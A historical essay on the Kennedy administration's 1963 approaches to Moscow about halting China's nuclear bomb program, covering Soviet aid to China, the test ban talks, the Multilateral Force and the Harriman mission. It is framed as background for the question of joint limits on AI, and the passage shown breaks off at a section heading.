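# The 1963 US approaches to Moscow about stopping China's bomb, and the question of joint limits on AI

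## China's bomb program and the three-way rivalry before 1963

In July 1963 the United States informally sounded out the Soviet Union, without making a proposal, on what the two governments might do to keep China from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not take up the matter, and China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Some people now ask whether the United States and China, also rivals, could hold other states and companies to limits on artificial intelligence. In 1963 one rival tried to recruit the other for a similar task.

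The United States, the Soviet Union and China were each at odds with the other two. American troops had fought Chinese troops in Korea, and the United States protected the Chinese Nationalists, who had lost the civil war in 1949 and moved their government to Taiwan. The Soviet Union was America's nuclear rival and, under a 1950 treaty, China's ally. By 1963 the treaty was still in force, but the alliance had little practical effect.

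### Why Mao wanted a bomb

Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, dismissed the atomic bomb as a paper tiger in 1946. American policy after the Korean War largely explains why he wanted one anyway. In October 1953 the Eisenhower administration adopted a directive that made nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" in the event of war. *Targeting China* (Jones 2008) describes the planning that followed, in which the US Strategic Air Command prepared to destroy China's military and industrial strength from the air. China could not have retaliated. Its leaders could not see these plans, but they did face American nuclear threats in the crisis that began in September 1954, when China shelled Jinmen (Quemoy), a Nationalist-held island just off the mainland, and the United States backed the Nationalists.

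On 15 January 1955, while the crisis continued, Mao and other senior party leaders heard reports from the minister of geology and the country's leading nuclear physicist. Prospectors had recently found uranium in two provinces. The historians Shen and Xia (2012), who worked from Chinese and Russian archives, write in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the meeting approved a weapons program under the code name 02. Mao was motivated by prestige as well as fear. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, write that he knew he could not neutralize American nuclear strength but thought that even a few weapons would raise China's standing. In April 1956 he told the party's Politburo, "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing" (Mao 1956, *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting*). In the same talk he asked the generals to accept a cut in military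 spending, from 30 to about 20 percent of the state budget, so that the economy could grow enough to pay for the bomb.

In Beijing in October 1954, Khrushchev told Mao that Soviet weapons already protected China and that building its own would waste scarce capital. But Mao did not want protection that another government could withdraw.

### What Moscow gave and what it kept back

Khrushchev first offered China a small research reactor for training and physics. In April 1955 the two governments agreed instead on a heavy-water reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) near Beijing, and from 1956 Chinese physicists also worked at a joint institute at Dubna, outside Moscow. All of this was nominally peaceful. On 15 October 1957, however, the two governments signed an agreement on "new technology for national defense." The Soviet Union agreed to help build a complete atomic industry, to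 sell equipment for enriching uranium, and to hand over a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints. Shen and Xia count six nuclear agreements, covering work from prospecting to test explosions. A Chinese official remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the ministry responsible; Russian sources give 640.

Shen and Xia think Khrushchev helped China build nuclear weapons in return for Mao's political support. An older explanation was that he had a romantic belief in world revolution and saw China as its second pillar. Khrushchev needed Mao's backing in 1954, during the struggle to succeed Stalin, and again in June 1957, when rivals in his own party tried to remove him. Mao declared his support in early July 1957, and before the end of the month the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing told the Chinese that Moscow would help with the new weapons. Shen and Xia infer the bargain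 from that timing, and the inference is a good one because Moscow had delayed and evaded earlier Chinese requests.

Soviet help was limited even at its most generous. Soviet bomb designers who lectured in China could discuss only a 1951 design, and each could discuss only his own part of it. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese weapons effort, complained that the Soviets wanted China to copy their outdated equipment.

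Sino-Soviet relations soured in the summer of 1958. China shelled Jinmen again without consulting the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev publicly offered nuclear protection for an operation he had not known about. The Chinese also put off a Soviet request for an American air-to-air missile that had landed unexploded on their territory, and eventually delivered it with a key part missing. Soviet officials began to find reasons not to ship the promised model bomb. They asked for a special storeroom and then objected to its security, while the model, by one Russian account, sat under guard in sealed railcars.

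In the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June and now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Soviet leaders refused to send China the bomb data for the time being. They said Western governments might wreck the talks on banning nuclear tests if they learned of such a transfer. They proposed to keep helping China build its nuclear industry and to reconsider the bomb data in about two years, and they promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would answer any attack on the socialist camp. Shen and Xia put more weight on Khrushchev's anger over 1958 than on the reason given in the letter, but the two explanations are reasonably compatible. Khrushchev had come to distrust Mao's judgment, and a Chinese bomb could also spoil his negotiation with Washington.

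Moscow meant the letter as a warning, in their reading, and some aid continued for another year. By 23 August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear specialists had left, taking important blueprints with them. Nine of the 30 promised industrial projects were complete. The Chinese named their first bomb project "596," after the year and month of the refusal. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing, Aleksei Brezhnev, later called the decision a blunder, because it came too late to stop the program and gave up Moscow's leverage over it. By the time the Americans asked for help in 1963, the Soviet government had already used up the one peaceful means of pressure that only it had.

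### Two routes to a bomb, and four places

An atomic bomb needs a core of material that can sustain a runaway chain reaction. The two candidate materials are produced in different kinds of plants.

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only about 0.7 percent, and engineers raise that share to around 90 percent for a weapon. China used gaseous diffusion, in which engineers turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pump it through porous barriers. Molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter and move about 0.4 percent faster, so a little more of them gets through. Each barrier raises the uranium-235 share by a tiny amount, so a plant links thousands of stages in a cascade, which is expensive and uses a great deal of electricity.

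Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons. In a step called reprocessing, chemists then dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium. A first bomb takes much less plutonium than uranium, and every nuclear power before China had used plutonium in its first bomb.

China set out to do the same. According to Zhang's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017), Chinese negotiators went to Moscow in April 1956 with no plan to ask for an enrichment plant, which they thought too expensive, but changed their minds during the talks. The Soviets were surprised, but after two days they agreed to supply diffusion equipment they had just retired. According to Swegle (2021), when the Soviet specialists left in 1960, the enrichment building at Lanzhou was finished and largely equipped, but work on the reactor at Jiuquan had barely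 begun. The Chinese ministry suspended the reactor and put its effort into Lanzhou, making enrichment the main route to a bomb.

Four places recur in accounts of the program. The dates below come from Burr and Richelson and from Zhang.

| Site | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Nuclear fuel plant; uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate step toward the gas for enrichment | Construction from 1958 |
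| Lanzhou | Gaseous diffusion plant for enriched uranium | Construction from 1958; first cascades running in April 1963; weapon-grade uranium from January 1964 |
| Jiuquan | Reactor and reprocessing for plutonium; also a uranium hexafluoride plant and the workshop for bomb cores | Hexafluoride plant running in November 1963; first core in May 1964; reactor running only in October 1966 |
| Lop Nur | Test site in the deserts of Xinjiang, in the far west | Work under way by 1960; first test on 16 October 1964 |

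American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and therefore misread the sites, a mistake that lasted until after the first test. Little time was left in any case, since part of the Lanzhou plant had been running for three months by July 1963. A raid could still have wrecked the plant, but Chinese engineers would have kept what they had learned by finishing it without Soviet help.

### The split, Taiwan and the test ban

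The Sino-Soviet split was the break between the Chinese and Soviet communist parties and governments. Clemens (1965), in *Moscow and Arms Control*, notes that the Chinese traced it to 1956, the year Khrushchev denounced Stalin, while the Soviets first blamed Chinese attacks of 1960 and later moved the date back to 1958. Mao objected to Moscow treating his party as a junior partner, and he took Soviet proposals of 1958 for a joint submarine fleet and a joint radio station as a bid for military control. The two sides also disagreed about nuclear war. Khrushchev had come to believe that it could end human life and that communists had to live alongside the West. Mao told a conference in Moscow in November 1957 that if half of mankind died in such a war, the other half would remain and the world would become socialist. The Cuban missile crisis and a border war between China and India, which broke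 out almost together in October 1962, brought the quarrel into the open.

Taiwan also divided China and the Soviet Union. The United States had signed a defense treaty with the Nationalists in December 1954 and had put nuclear weapons on the island by the second crisis there, in 1958. Mao regarded Taiwan as unfinished business from the civil war, while Khrushchev thought his ally could drag him into a war with America over it. In the late 1950s, Australian diplomats reported in a *Cablegram from embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* that Soviet officials had twice suggested to the US ambassador in Moscow that Washington keep firm control of the Nationalists while Moscow restrained Beijing. The State Department expected nothing to come of it, but the suggestion shows that Soviet officials were familiar with the idea of each superpower taking responsibility for its own Chinese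 client before Kennedy took office.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating in Geneva since 1958 to ban nuclear tests. Their hardest problem was inspection, because instruments could not reliably detect underground explosions and Moscow was wary of foreign inspectors on its soil. China was not part of the talks, and if a treaty took effect before its first test, it would have to either give up the bomb or defy the three governments that had written the ban. The chief of the Chinese general staff said in 1961 that China would not let a test ban "cheat" it out of a nuclear arsenal, according to a CIA daily bulletin cited in Burr (2014), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*. In their letter of June 1959, the Soviet leaders had warned that a Chinese test after a ban would give the West grounds to abandon the agreement.

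Clemens, writing in 1965 from published polemics and without archives, concluded that the Chinese threat pushed Moscow toward agreement with the West more strongly than loyalty to China held it back. His judgment fits the 1959 documents that have since become available, but it concerns treaties. A Soviet leader could want a treaty that embarrassed Mao without wanting the United States to bomb the nuclear plant at Lanzhou.

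### West Germany and the Multilateral Force

Moscow feared a West German bomb more than a Chinese one. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war that Germany began against it in 1941. By the late 1950s West Germany was rich, armed and a member of NATO, the American-led alliance, and some of its politicians were asking for a say over nuclear weapons.

Washington's answer was the Multilateral Force (MLF), a planned NATO-controlled fleet armed with nuclear missiles that would give West Germany a share in nuclear decisions. The Americans had begun looking for such arrangements after 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik and the long-range missiles behind it led Europeans to wonder whether the United States would still risk its own cities to defend theirs. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) dates the first announcement within NATO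 to December 1960 and the public one to December 1962. The missiles would sail on surface ships, and nobody could fire them without American consent. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, accepted those terms in April 1963 (Kustnetsov, *The Multilateral Force debates*).

American officials thought the MLF would help prevent a German bomb, because a government with a share in a common force would have less reason to build its own. Soviet officials saw the MLF as a step toward a German bomb. Vasilii Kuznetsov, whom Khrushchev sent to reassure the East Germans in October 1963, explained this worry in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Discussion between Soviet Marshal V. V. Kuznetsov and the SED Politburo* (1963). He said that treaties of the 1950s forbade West Germany to produce nuclear weapons, but that it could still receive them from outside and could make them quickly if those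 treaties fell. A common NATO force would bring it closer to controlling nuclear weapons. The main Soviet goal was therefore "to bind West Germany's hands."

Some American evidence supports the Soviet suspicion that the MLF was really about Bonn. The State Department's intelligence staff found that among NATO allies without nuclear weapons, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Greece were "relatively satisfied" with having no share in them and only West Germany was restive, according to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The allies never built the MLF, so this finding cannot settle who was right about its effect. But it does explain why the two superpowers could agree that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous and disagree about where to start. Washington worried most about China, which was formally allied to Moscow, while Moscow worried most about West Germany, an American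 ally. The MLF was therefore an obvious concession for the Americans to offer in a bargain over China.

### Preventive strikes, joint action and acquiescence

The difference between preventive and preemptive strikes matters for what Kennedy's officials discussed. A preventive strike is meant to stop a capability that an opponent may have in the future. A preemptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the striker believes is imminent. China had no nuclear weapons in 1963, so any raid on its plants would have been preventive, and the planners could not have justified it as stopping an imminent attack.

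The other distinction is between joint action, which two powers plan and carry out together, and acquiescence, which is one power's agreement, spoken or silent, not to oppose what another does. In a 1964 interview, quoted at the start of Burr and Richelson's study, William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled how Kennedy would think aloud about an anonymous airplane that might take out the Chinese facilities: "maybe we could do it, or maybe the Soviet Union could do it." Either power's strike would have needed only acquiescence from the other.

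Soviet acquiescence alone mattered a great deal, because the 1950 treaty bound the Soviet Union to help China against an invader with all the means at its disposal. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had warned in December 1953 that all-out war with China might bring in the Soviet Union and isolate the United States from its allies. By 1963 the Sino-Soviet alliance had collapsed, but the treaty was still in force, and an American president who ordered a raid without first hearing from Moscow would have had to guess whether Khrushchev meant to honor it.

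## Kennedy looks for a way to stop China, 1961 to June 1963

The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed John F. Kennedy from the start of his presidency in January 1961, but Burr and Richelson rank it below Cuba, Laos and Berlin among his concerns, and for two years he did little about it. His adviser Walt Rostow recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s." In October 1961, according to Turner's *Containment and Engagement* (2008), Kennedy told a journalist that once the Chinese had the bomb "they will dominate Southeast Asia." That month he also complained privately of their "irresponsible and callous attitude" toward nuclear war, thinking of remarks like Mao's at the 1957 Moscow conference. American diplomats in Hong Kong thought Mao was defending his old doctrine of protracted war and had a "healthy respect"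 for nuclear weapons, but Turner finds little sign that their view influenced senior officials.

Most of those officials knew that China was decades away from a militarily important arsenal, but they feared the political effects of a test. A State Department report of September 1961 predicted that many Asians would take a test as proof that communism was "the wave of the future," and that their governments would loosen their ties with Washington. CIA analysts worried that other countries would then want bombs of their own.

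The first two proposals assumed that China would test a bomb, and neither would have delayed it. In September 1961 George McGhee, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Council, proposed that the United States encourage, and perhaps help, India to explode a bomb first. His colleagues reduced this to a leading question for the White House science adviser to ask India's atomic energy chief. Secretary of State Dean Rusk vetoed even the question, because helping one more country toward the bomb would start the United States down "a jungle path from which I see no exit." A year later he approved a milder McGhee plan, a propaganda campaign to advertise American strength and spread the idea that the Chinese were behind schedule, so that Asians would respond to a test by asking why it had taken so long.

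### Vienna, June 1961

By June 1961 Kennedy was wondering whether the Sino-Soviet split might let Washington and Moscow restrain China together. Burr and Richelson write that he raised the problem of a nuclear China with Khrushchev in Vienna that month, but that Khrushchev, who had not accepted that the break with Beijing was permanent, showed no interest.

There is little evidence of what Kennedy wanted from the exchange. The historian Gordon Chang argues that Kennedy hoped to draw out Khrushchev's views on what could be done about the Chinese program, but Turner objects that the evidence for this is inferential. Burr and Richelson say that the first senior American to raise the matter directly with a Soviet official may have been someone else, two years later, so Kennedy's remarks in Vienna were probably general.

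Kennedy also came home thinking that Khrushchev was about as indifferent to nuclear war as Mao, and not a natural partner against reckless men in Beijing. He told the journalist Hugh Sidey that when he spoke of a nuclear exchange killing seventy million people in ten minutes, Khrushchev "just looked at me as if to say, 'So what?'"

Kennedy's opinion of Khrushchev improved after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles and then showed interest in arms control. By then, China specialists at the CIA and the State Department were describing the Soviet leaders as more responsible than the Chinese. Soviet diplomats had also given some encouragement in August 1962 by responding favorably to American proposals for an international nonproliferation agreement, and the Chinese had protested bitterly.

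### Three weeks in January 1963

On 10 January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, told John McCone, the director of the CIA, that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear program were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. According to the memorandum of their conversation, which Turner quotes, Bundy said Kennedy thought nuclear weapons in Chinese hands would upset world politics so badly that "it would be intolerable to the United States and to the West." Bundy also said the United States might declare further Chinese work on nuclear weapons unacceptable and prepare "some form of action" in case China did not stop.

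The CIA record was made at the time, but it is a secondhand account, through Bundy, of what the president thought. Bundy and McCone did not discuss what the action might be. McCone spoke mainly about intelligence, admitting that his agency knew very little for certain and describing plans to find out more. A week later Bundy and W. Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official who had been ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War, agreed to set up a group from several departments to study China's long-term military potential. If McCone began any planning of his own, the records were still classified when Burr and Richelson wrote in 2000.

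Kennedy gave his own views to a larger audience on 22 January, when he spoke without notes for about forty minutes to the National Security Council and many other officials. He mentioned China near the end, in a few sentences about the proposed test ban, and several people wrote down what they heard.

According to the State Department's *Notes on Remarks of President Kennedy, January 22*, Kennedy was greatly concerned about a Chinese bomb, thought that a test ban might produce pressure against it, and called the Chinese "our major antagonists of the late 60's and beyond." A CIA note-taker's version, the State Department's *Notes on Remarks of President Kennedy Prepared by a "CIA Rapporteur," undated*, has him saying that if China got the bomb the United States would have "great difficulty in protecting Asia," and that a ban binding only the Americans and the Russians was "not worth very much."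 General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by Gen. Taylor, January 22* that the ban would lapse if the Chinese started testing. Burr and Richelson quote a further record in which Kennedy called halting or delaying the Chinese bomb "our primary purpose" in the negotiations. That phrase is stronger than anything in the other three versions, and Turner points out that Kennedy had other reasons for wanting a ban, including slowing the arms race and improving relations with Moscow.

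Kennedy did not mention force against China in any of the first three versions. He talked several times about using force against Cuba and told the military to be ready to move there quickly.

He also never explained how a treaty that China was sure to reject could keep China from testing. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later raised this objection, and the only means he could suggest was world opinion. Turner adds that some of Kennedy's advisers hoped Moscow still had enough influence in Beijing to make the Chinese give up. Mao had built the program to escape outside pressure, so neither was likely to stop it.

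But the ban depended heavily on China. Rusk had told the Japanese foreign minister in December 1962 that a Chinese test would "destroy" a test ban treaty. If Rusk was right, Kennedy had to prevent the Chinese test for the treaty to last, and he would have to consider harsher methods if opinion and Soviet persuasion failed.

In a letter to Kennedy on 23 January, Harriman proposed a US-Soviet "understanding" on Germany and China, based on the test ban and nonproliferation agreements already under discussion. He shared the Soviet fear of a German bomb, and his conversations with Soviet diplomats had given him the impression that they thought a test ban could be used against China. He wrote that if the two governments reached an agreement, together they could "compel China to stop nuclear development, threatening to take out the facilities if necessary." This is the earliest clear proposal for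 a joint superpower threat against China in the papers that historians have found.

The bargain was appealing because it would protect each side from the bomb it feared most, but Washington had more to offer. West Germany had no weapons program, depended on American protection and had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so Washington could give Moscow a fairly solid assurance that the Germans would not get the bomb. Moscow had lost its comparable hold on China by withdrawing its aid. It could only threaten China, which was still formally its ally, or consent to an American threat.

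### The Joint Chiefs' study of 29 April

In February Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might use "persuasion, pressure, or coercion" to get China to sign a test ban. Their reply, dated 29 April, was a 31-page study with a covering memorandum from General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, who was acting as chairman. Both documents are now public.

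The chiefs thought that even a small Chinese arsenal could shield conventional attacks and communist insurgencies in the region, and that a cornered Chinese leadership might use it on American bases or allies. A week later the State Department's intelligence staff disagreed, predicting in a report that Burr has published that China would avoid "rash military action" because it was weak, feared nuclear retaliation and could not count on Soviet help.

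The chiefs then set out the available measures. The inducements included more trade, food aid and membership in international organizations. The indirect measures were diplomatic and propaganda campaigns. The direct measures began with infiltration, sabotage or an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, followed by a naval blockade; a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border; conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants; and finally the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a "selected CHICOM target" (CHICOM was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). The United States could take these steps alone or through allies, with open Soviet help or tacit Soviet consent.

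The chiefs were confident that American aircraft could destroy the plants they had identified, with conventional or nuclear bombs, but they doubted that this would achieve what Nitze had asked for. LeMay wrote that it was "unrealistic to use overt military force" to make China sign, since a government that signed under duress might not keep its word. He also warned that if the United States acted alone, China would probably retaliate, the fighting could escalate, and Washington would find it hard to justify the attack to the rest of the world. The chiefs thought the United States could defeat a Chinese attack on its Asian allies, though it would probably need tactical nuclear weapons. They also expected the Soviet Union to come to China's aid if the American measures were aggressive enough.

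The Joint Chiefs thought blockades and conventional attacks would be more effective with Soviet participation or approval. In the case of air strikes on the nuclear plants, Soviet support could well decide whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in. According to Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), the chiefs concluded that "joint US/Soviet measures" were the best means available, but they were skeptical that Moscow would agree.

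The chiefs' argument has two weak points. First, they assumed that Moscow was better placed than Washington to influence Beijing, and Burr and Richelson think this underestimated the depth of the split. Even without that influence, the Soviet Union could have removed the danger of a wider war by standing aside while others bombed, but it could not have persuaded Mao to give in. Second, Nitze had asked about getting China to sign a treaty, and air strikes are a poor way to do that. A raid meant only to wreck a plant and gain a few years would not have needed China's signature or good faith, so LeMay's main objection hardly applies to it, although his warnings about retaliation and world opinion do. The chiefs also opposed the test ban, so they had little reason to be hopeful about a plan to bring China into it.

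### Bundy tries the Soviet ambassador

Rusk was already arguing with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, about the Multilateral Force, the planned NATO missile fleet. The Americans wanted the nuclear powers to declare that they would not transfer nuclear weapons to other governments. The Soviets said the fleet would be such a transfer. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin*, Rusk answered that no national government would be able to fire the missiles on its own, and that the aim was to stop national nuclear forces everywhere, including in countries allied to neither superpower.

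On another occasion Rusk told Dobrynin that Moscow should not let the fleet hold up an agreement on transfers. He also wondered aloud whether the Soviets were avoiding a test ban because they were in talks with the Chinese, who by every indication would not join one. Dobrynin "offered no comment" on this, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador*.

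Bundy raised the subject more directly over lunch on 17 May 1963, when he suggested to Dobrynin a "private and serious exchange of views" on the Chinese nuclear problem. Burr and Richelson think this may have been the first such sounding by a senior American. Dobrynin would not discuss China and complained instead about the Multilateral Force, which he said made it no easier for his government to deal with China's nuclear ambitions. Bundy told him that the force was in the Soviet interest, since it would tie West Germany more closely to NATO and discourage any "adventurous notions" there.

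This account comes from Bundy's own memorandum, and there is no Soviet version to compare it with. Dobrynin may have been setting a condition, so that his government would talk about China if the Americans dropped the Multilateral Force. Or he may have been using a standing grievance to get out of an awkward conversation, in which case dropping the force would not have led to talks. The memorandum does not show which he meant, but several people in Washington went on to assume that he was setting a condition.

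### Barber's paper and the price in Europe

On 10 June Kennedy announced that Khrushchev would receive a senior American envoy in Moscow to discuss a test ban, and he chose Harriman. Officials then disagreed about what else Harriman should raise. Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants, wanted him to seek an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, with China as a central problem. Burr and Richelson explain this partly by the chiefs' opposition to a test ban. They draw on a memorandum in which William Smith of the National Security Council staff reconstructed these events two months later, in August 1963.

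Before the mission, officials put Barber's own paper, "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability," in a top-secret briefing book of about 12 June for the American negotiators. Barber proposed joint moves that began with "political persuasion" led by Moscow and ended with "jointly conducted U.S.-Soviet air strikes" on the smallest necessary set of Chinese installations. He was sure that the Soviets would never take part unless Washington dropped the Multilateral Force or substantially changed it.

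The raid by both air forces that Barber described went well beyond Harriman's January letter, in which Harriman had written of threatening the plants. Barber's paper shows that a Pentagon official took joint action seriously enough to write it up, and that others thought the negotiators should have the paper, but it does not show that Kennedy approved the idea.

Kennedy was at least willing to discuss what the United States might give up for Soviet cooperation. At a meeting a few weeks before Harriman left, William Foster of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency mentioned the possibility of working with the Soviets against the Chinese program, and Kennedy raised the idea of "giving up the MLF concept" as part of a nonproliferation agreement. Bundy saw the MLF as a "bargaining point." Rusk objected at once that the allies were too heavily committed to the project for Washington to abandon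 it then, and Kennedy did not press him.

Rusk had a strong case. Adenauer had accepted the American terms for the fleet only two months earlier, and the United States would have been trading away a promise to its allies for help in Asia that no Soviet official had offered. Kennedy had made a similar argument in January. In the same talk where he raised his worries about China, he told officials to push "hard and fast" on the multilateral plan, because it preserved American influence in Europe and kept the Europeans somewhat dependent on American power. He was nevertheless willing to consider trading it in June, which is good evidence of how much the Chinese bomb troubled him.

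Seaborg's diary entry for 21 June also describes a White House meeting on the coming Moscow talks, very probably the same one. Kennedy asked how the Americans should handle China there. Foster replied that if the United States could get together with the Soviets, they could deal with the Chinese, even if that took "an accidental drop on their facilities." The government left out the accidental drop when it first published the entry in its official series of diplomatic documents, but the Department of Energy later released it on request, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Foster presumably meant a bombing that the attackers would pass off as a mistake, though it is hard to see how anyone could have staged such an accident deep in the Chinese interior. According to Burr, a rough transcript made from a tape of the meeting exists,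 but it was still classified when he wrote.

At the end of June, two weeks before Harriman reached Moscow, Kennedy discussed China with Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, whose government was also a party to the test ban talks. They looked for a way to bind Beijing to the treaty and discussed "methods" of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which the minutes do not describe. Macmillan suggested a "joint note with the Russians to the Chinese," the only joint measure in the minutes. Kennedy agreed that they had to find some way to restrain China, and said that the United States would have to resume its own tests once the Chinese had tested.

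### What Kennedy meant by action

The most vivid evidence that Kennedy wanted to bomb the Chinese plants is Foster's recollection in an interview on 5 August 1964, less than a year after the assassination. Foster said that Kennedy had been willing to "consider politically dangerous moves" against China and would have sacrificed the Multilateral Force to get Soviet cooperation "in taking action, if necessary physically." The remark about an "anonymous airplane" and Kennedy's supposed comment that the Chinese had "only" a couple of facilities come from the same interview, which was classified until 1994.

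The June record confirms one part of this account, that Kennedy raised the surrender of the fleet. The airplane is more doubtful. The closest thing to it in a document of the time is the "accidental drop" in Seaborg's diary, where the speaker is Foster. He may have been repeating an idea he had picked up from the president, or a year later he may have credited the president with an idea that was really Foster's. The closed transcript might settle this. Even if Foster remembered correctly, he was describing a president who wondered aloud about an anonymous airplane, not one who ordered anyone to find one.

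Other participants later played the matter down. Bundy wrote in 1988 that discussions of preventive action had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent." Rusk said in interviews in the mid-1980s that the idea had been "almost summarily rejected," in part because the Chinese would have rebuilt the plants with stronger defenses and might have struck back in the region. Neither was a neutral witness, since Bundy had himself raised the idea with the Soviet ambassador and Rusk had helped to hold the policy back.

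Historians have divided along similar lines. Burr and Richelson hold that Kennedy and his advisers did much more than talk. Turner thinks that senior officials never gave preventive strikes sustained attention, and that their conversations had an "exploratory, musing quality." He argues that much of the talk about Soviet cooperation concerned a less drastic bargain, in which Washington would somehow bring France into the test ban and Moscow would do the same with China. Neither country was willing to join, since France had been testing bombs since 1960 and China was determined to begin. Turner concedes that the indirect evidence suggests Kennedy saw military action as one possible form of cooperation.

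Turner's argument is stronger for the period up to June 1963. Burr and Richelson's best evidence of actual military planning comes from after the Moscow talks. Before the talks there was a study of options by reluctant generals, a staff paper by a Pentagon assistant, and much discussion, but no one is known to have ordered a plan of attack. Still, Bundy's word "talk" is too dismissive. By Bundy's own account, Kennedy had called a Chinese bomb intolerable, and Kennedy's military advisers had told him that Soviet cooperation could decide whether a raid led to a wider war. Harriman arrived in Moscow on 14 July, and the next day Kennedy cabled him instructions to find out what Khrushchev would do, or would let the United States do.

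## The Moscow talks of July 1963

Harriman stopped in London on the way to Moscow. Macmillan gave the two delegations lunch on 12 July and then spoke privately with Harriman. They agreed that China was such a sensitive subject that Harriman should raise it with Khrushchev alone. Macmillan also offered to find whatever special arrangement might bring France into the test ban, as Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963).

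A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping, a senior party leader, had been in Moscow since 5 July to argue over the Sino-Soviet split. On 14 July, the day Harriman arrived, the Soviets published a 35,000-word reply to the Chinese. *The President's Intelligence Checklist* (1963), the CIA's daily briefing for Kennedy, called the reply "vindictive" and added that the two sides seemed unable even to agree on how to end their talks.

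### The first meeting, 15 July

Khrushchev received Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, in his Kremlin office at three in the afternoon. Fifteen people were present, including advisers and interpreters, so Harriman could not raise China in private as he had planned. According to Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev listed the topics for the talks as a test ban, a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, disarmament and a German peace treaty.

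Khrushchev began by withdrawing his earlier offer of two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. He compared Western inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. The withdrawal ended any hope of banning underground tests, and both sides turned to a ban that needed no inspectors, covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Harriman raised the subject of China after a discussion of France. The Soviet draft treaty mentioned France, and Khrushchev agreed to drop the reference because no French representative was present. Harriman then said that France was not the only problem and quoted Kennedy's 10 June speech, in which Kennedy said that a test ban would help the nuclear powers deal with the further spread of nuclear arms. Khrushchev replied that France already had nuclear weapons and the other countries did not. When Harriman asked about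 the Chinese People's Republic, Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where it was. He suggested that Harriman go to Peking, if he could get a visa.

Near the end of the meeting Harriman tried again, saying he wanted to discuss, before he went home, what would happen when China exploded its bomb. Khrushchev said he would be glad to talk, but saw no use in discussing "what might happen somewhere." He argued that a Chinese explosion would not change the "correlation of forces," the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, because exploding one bomb was a different matter from producing weapons, as Britain and France had found. He said only the United States and the Soviet Union could afford to accumulate weapons, and he stressed the words "so far."

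Harriman pointed out that Soviet newspapers were full of alarm about Chinese views on nuclear war. Khrushchev admitted the difference of opinion but said his "Chinese friends" would surely come to see that the Soviet position was more realistic. When Harriman remarked that Stalin had never liked Mao, Khrushchev laughed and said Harriman wanted him expelled from the party, since people could say a capitalist was supporting his views. He added that he was only joking.

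### Kennedy's two requests

The meeting ended at 6:20 p.m., when it was still morning in Washington, and Harriman cabled a first summary the same day. In an instruction to Harriman also dated 15 July, Kennedy addressed Khrushchev's argument about arsenals, writing that even with small forces, a nuclear China "could be very dangerous to us all." According to Burr and Richelson, he told Harriman to find out what Khrushchev thought about curbing or stopping the Chinese program, and whether he would agree "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" for that purpose.

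Kennedy's two requests would have had different drawbacks for Khrushchev. Soviet action could have meant anything from another appeal to Mao to an air raid, and Moscow would have had to carry it out. The Soviets had already withdrawn their specialists and blueprints, so they had few means of pressure left except force and their remaining trade with China.

Moscow could have accepted American action without taking part in it. American planners needed that acceptance more than they needed Soviet help, because the Joint Chiefs feared that a raid without Soviet acceptance would escalate. But Khrushchev would have been agreeing in advance to an attack on China, which the 1950 treaty obliged him to defend, and the Americans would have known that he had agreed.

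Kennedy wanted Harriman to find out what action Khrushchev would take himself or would tolerate from the United States. He did not ask for joint action, although Barber's June paper had ended by describing American and Soviet aircraft bombing the plants together. He also did not say what "action" meant, and Harriman had no plan to offer if Khrushchev showed interest.

### Harriman's theory of the test ban

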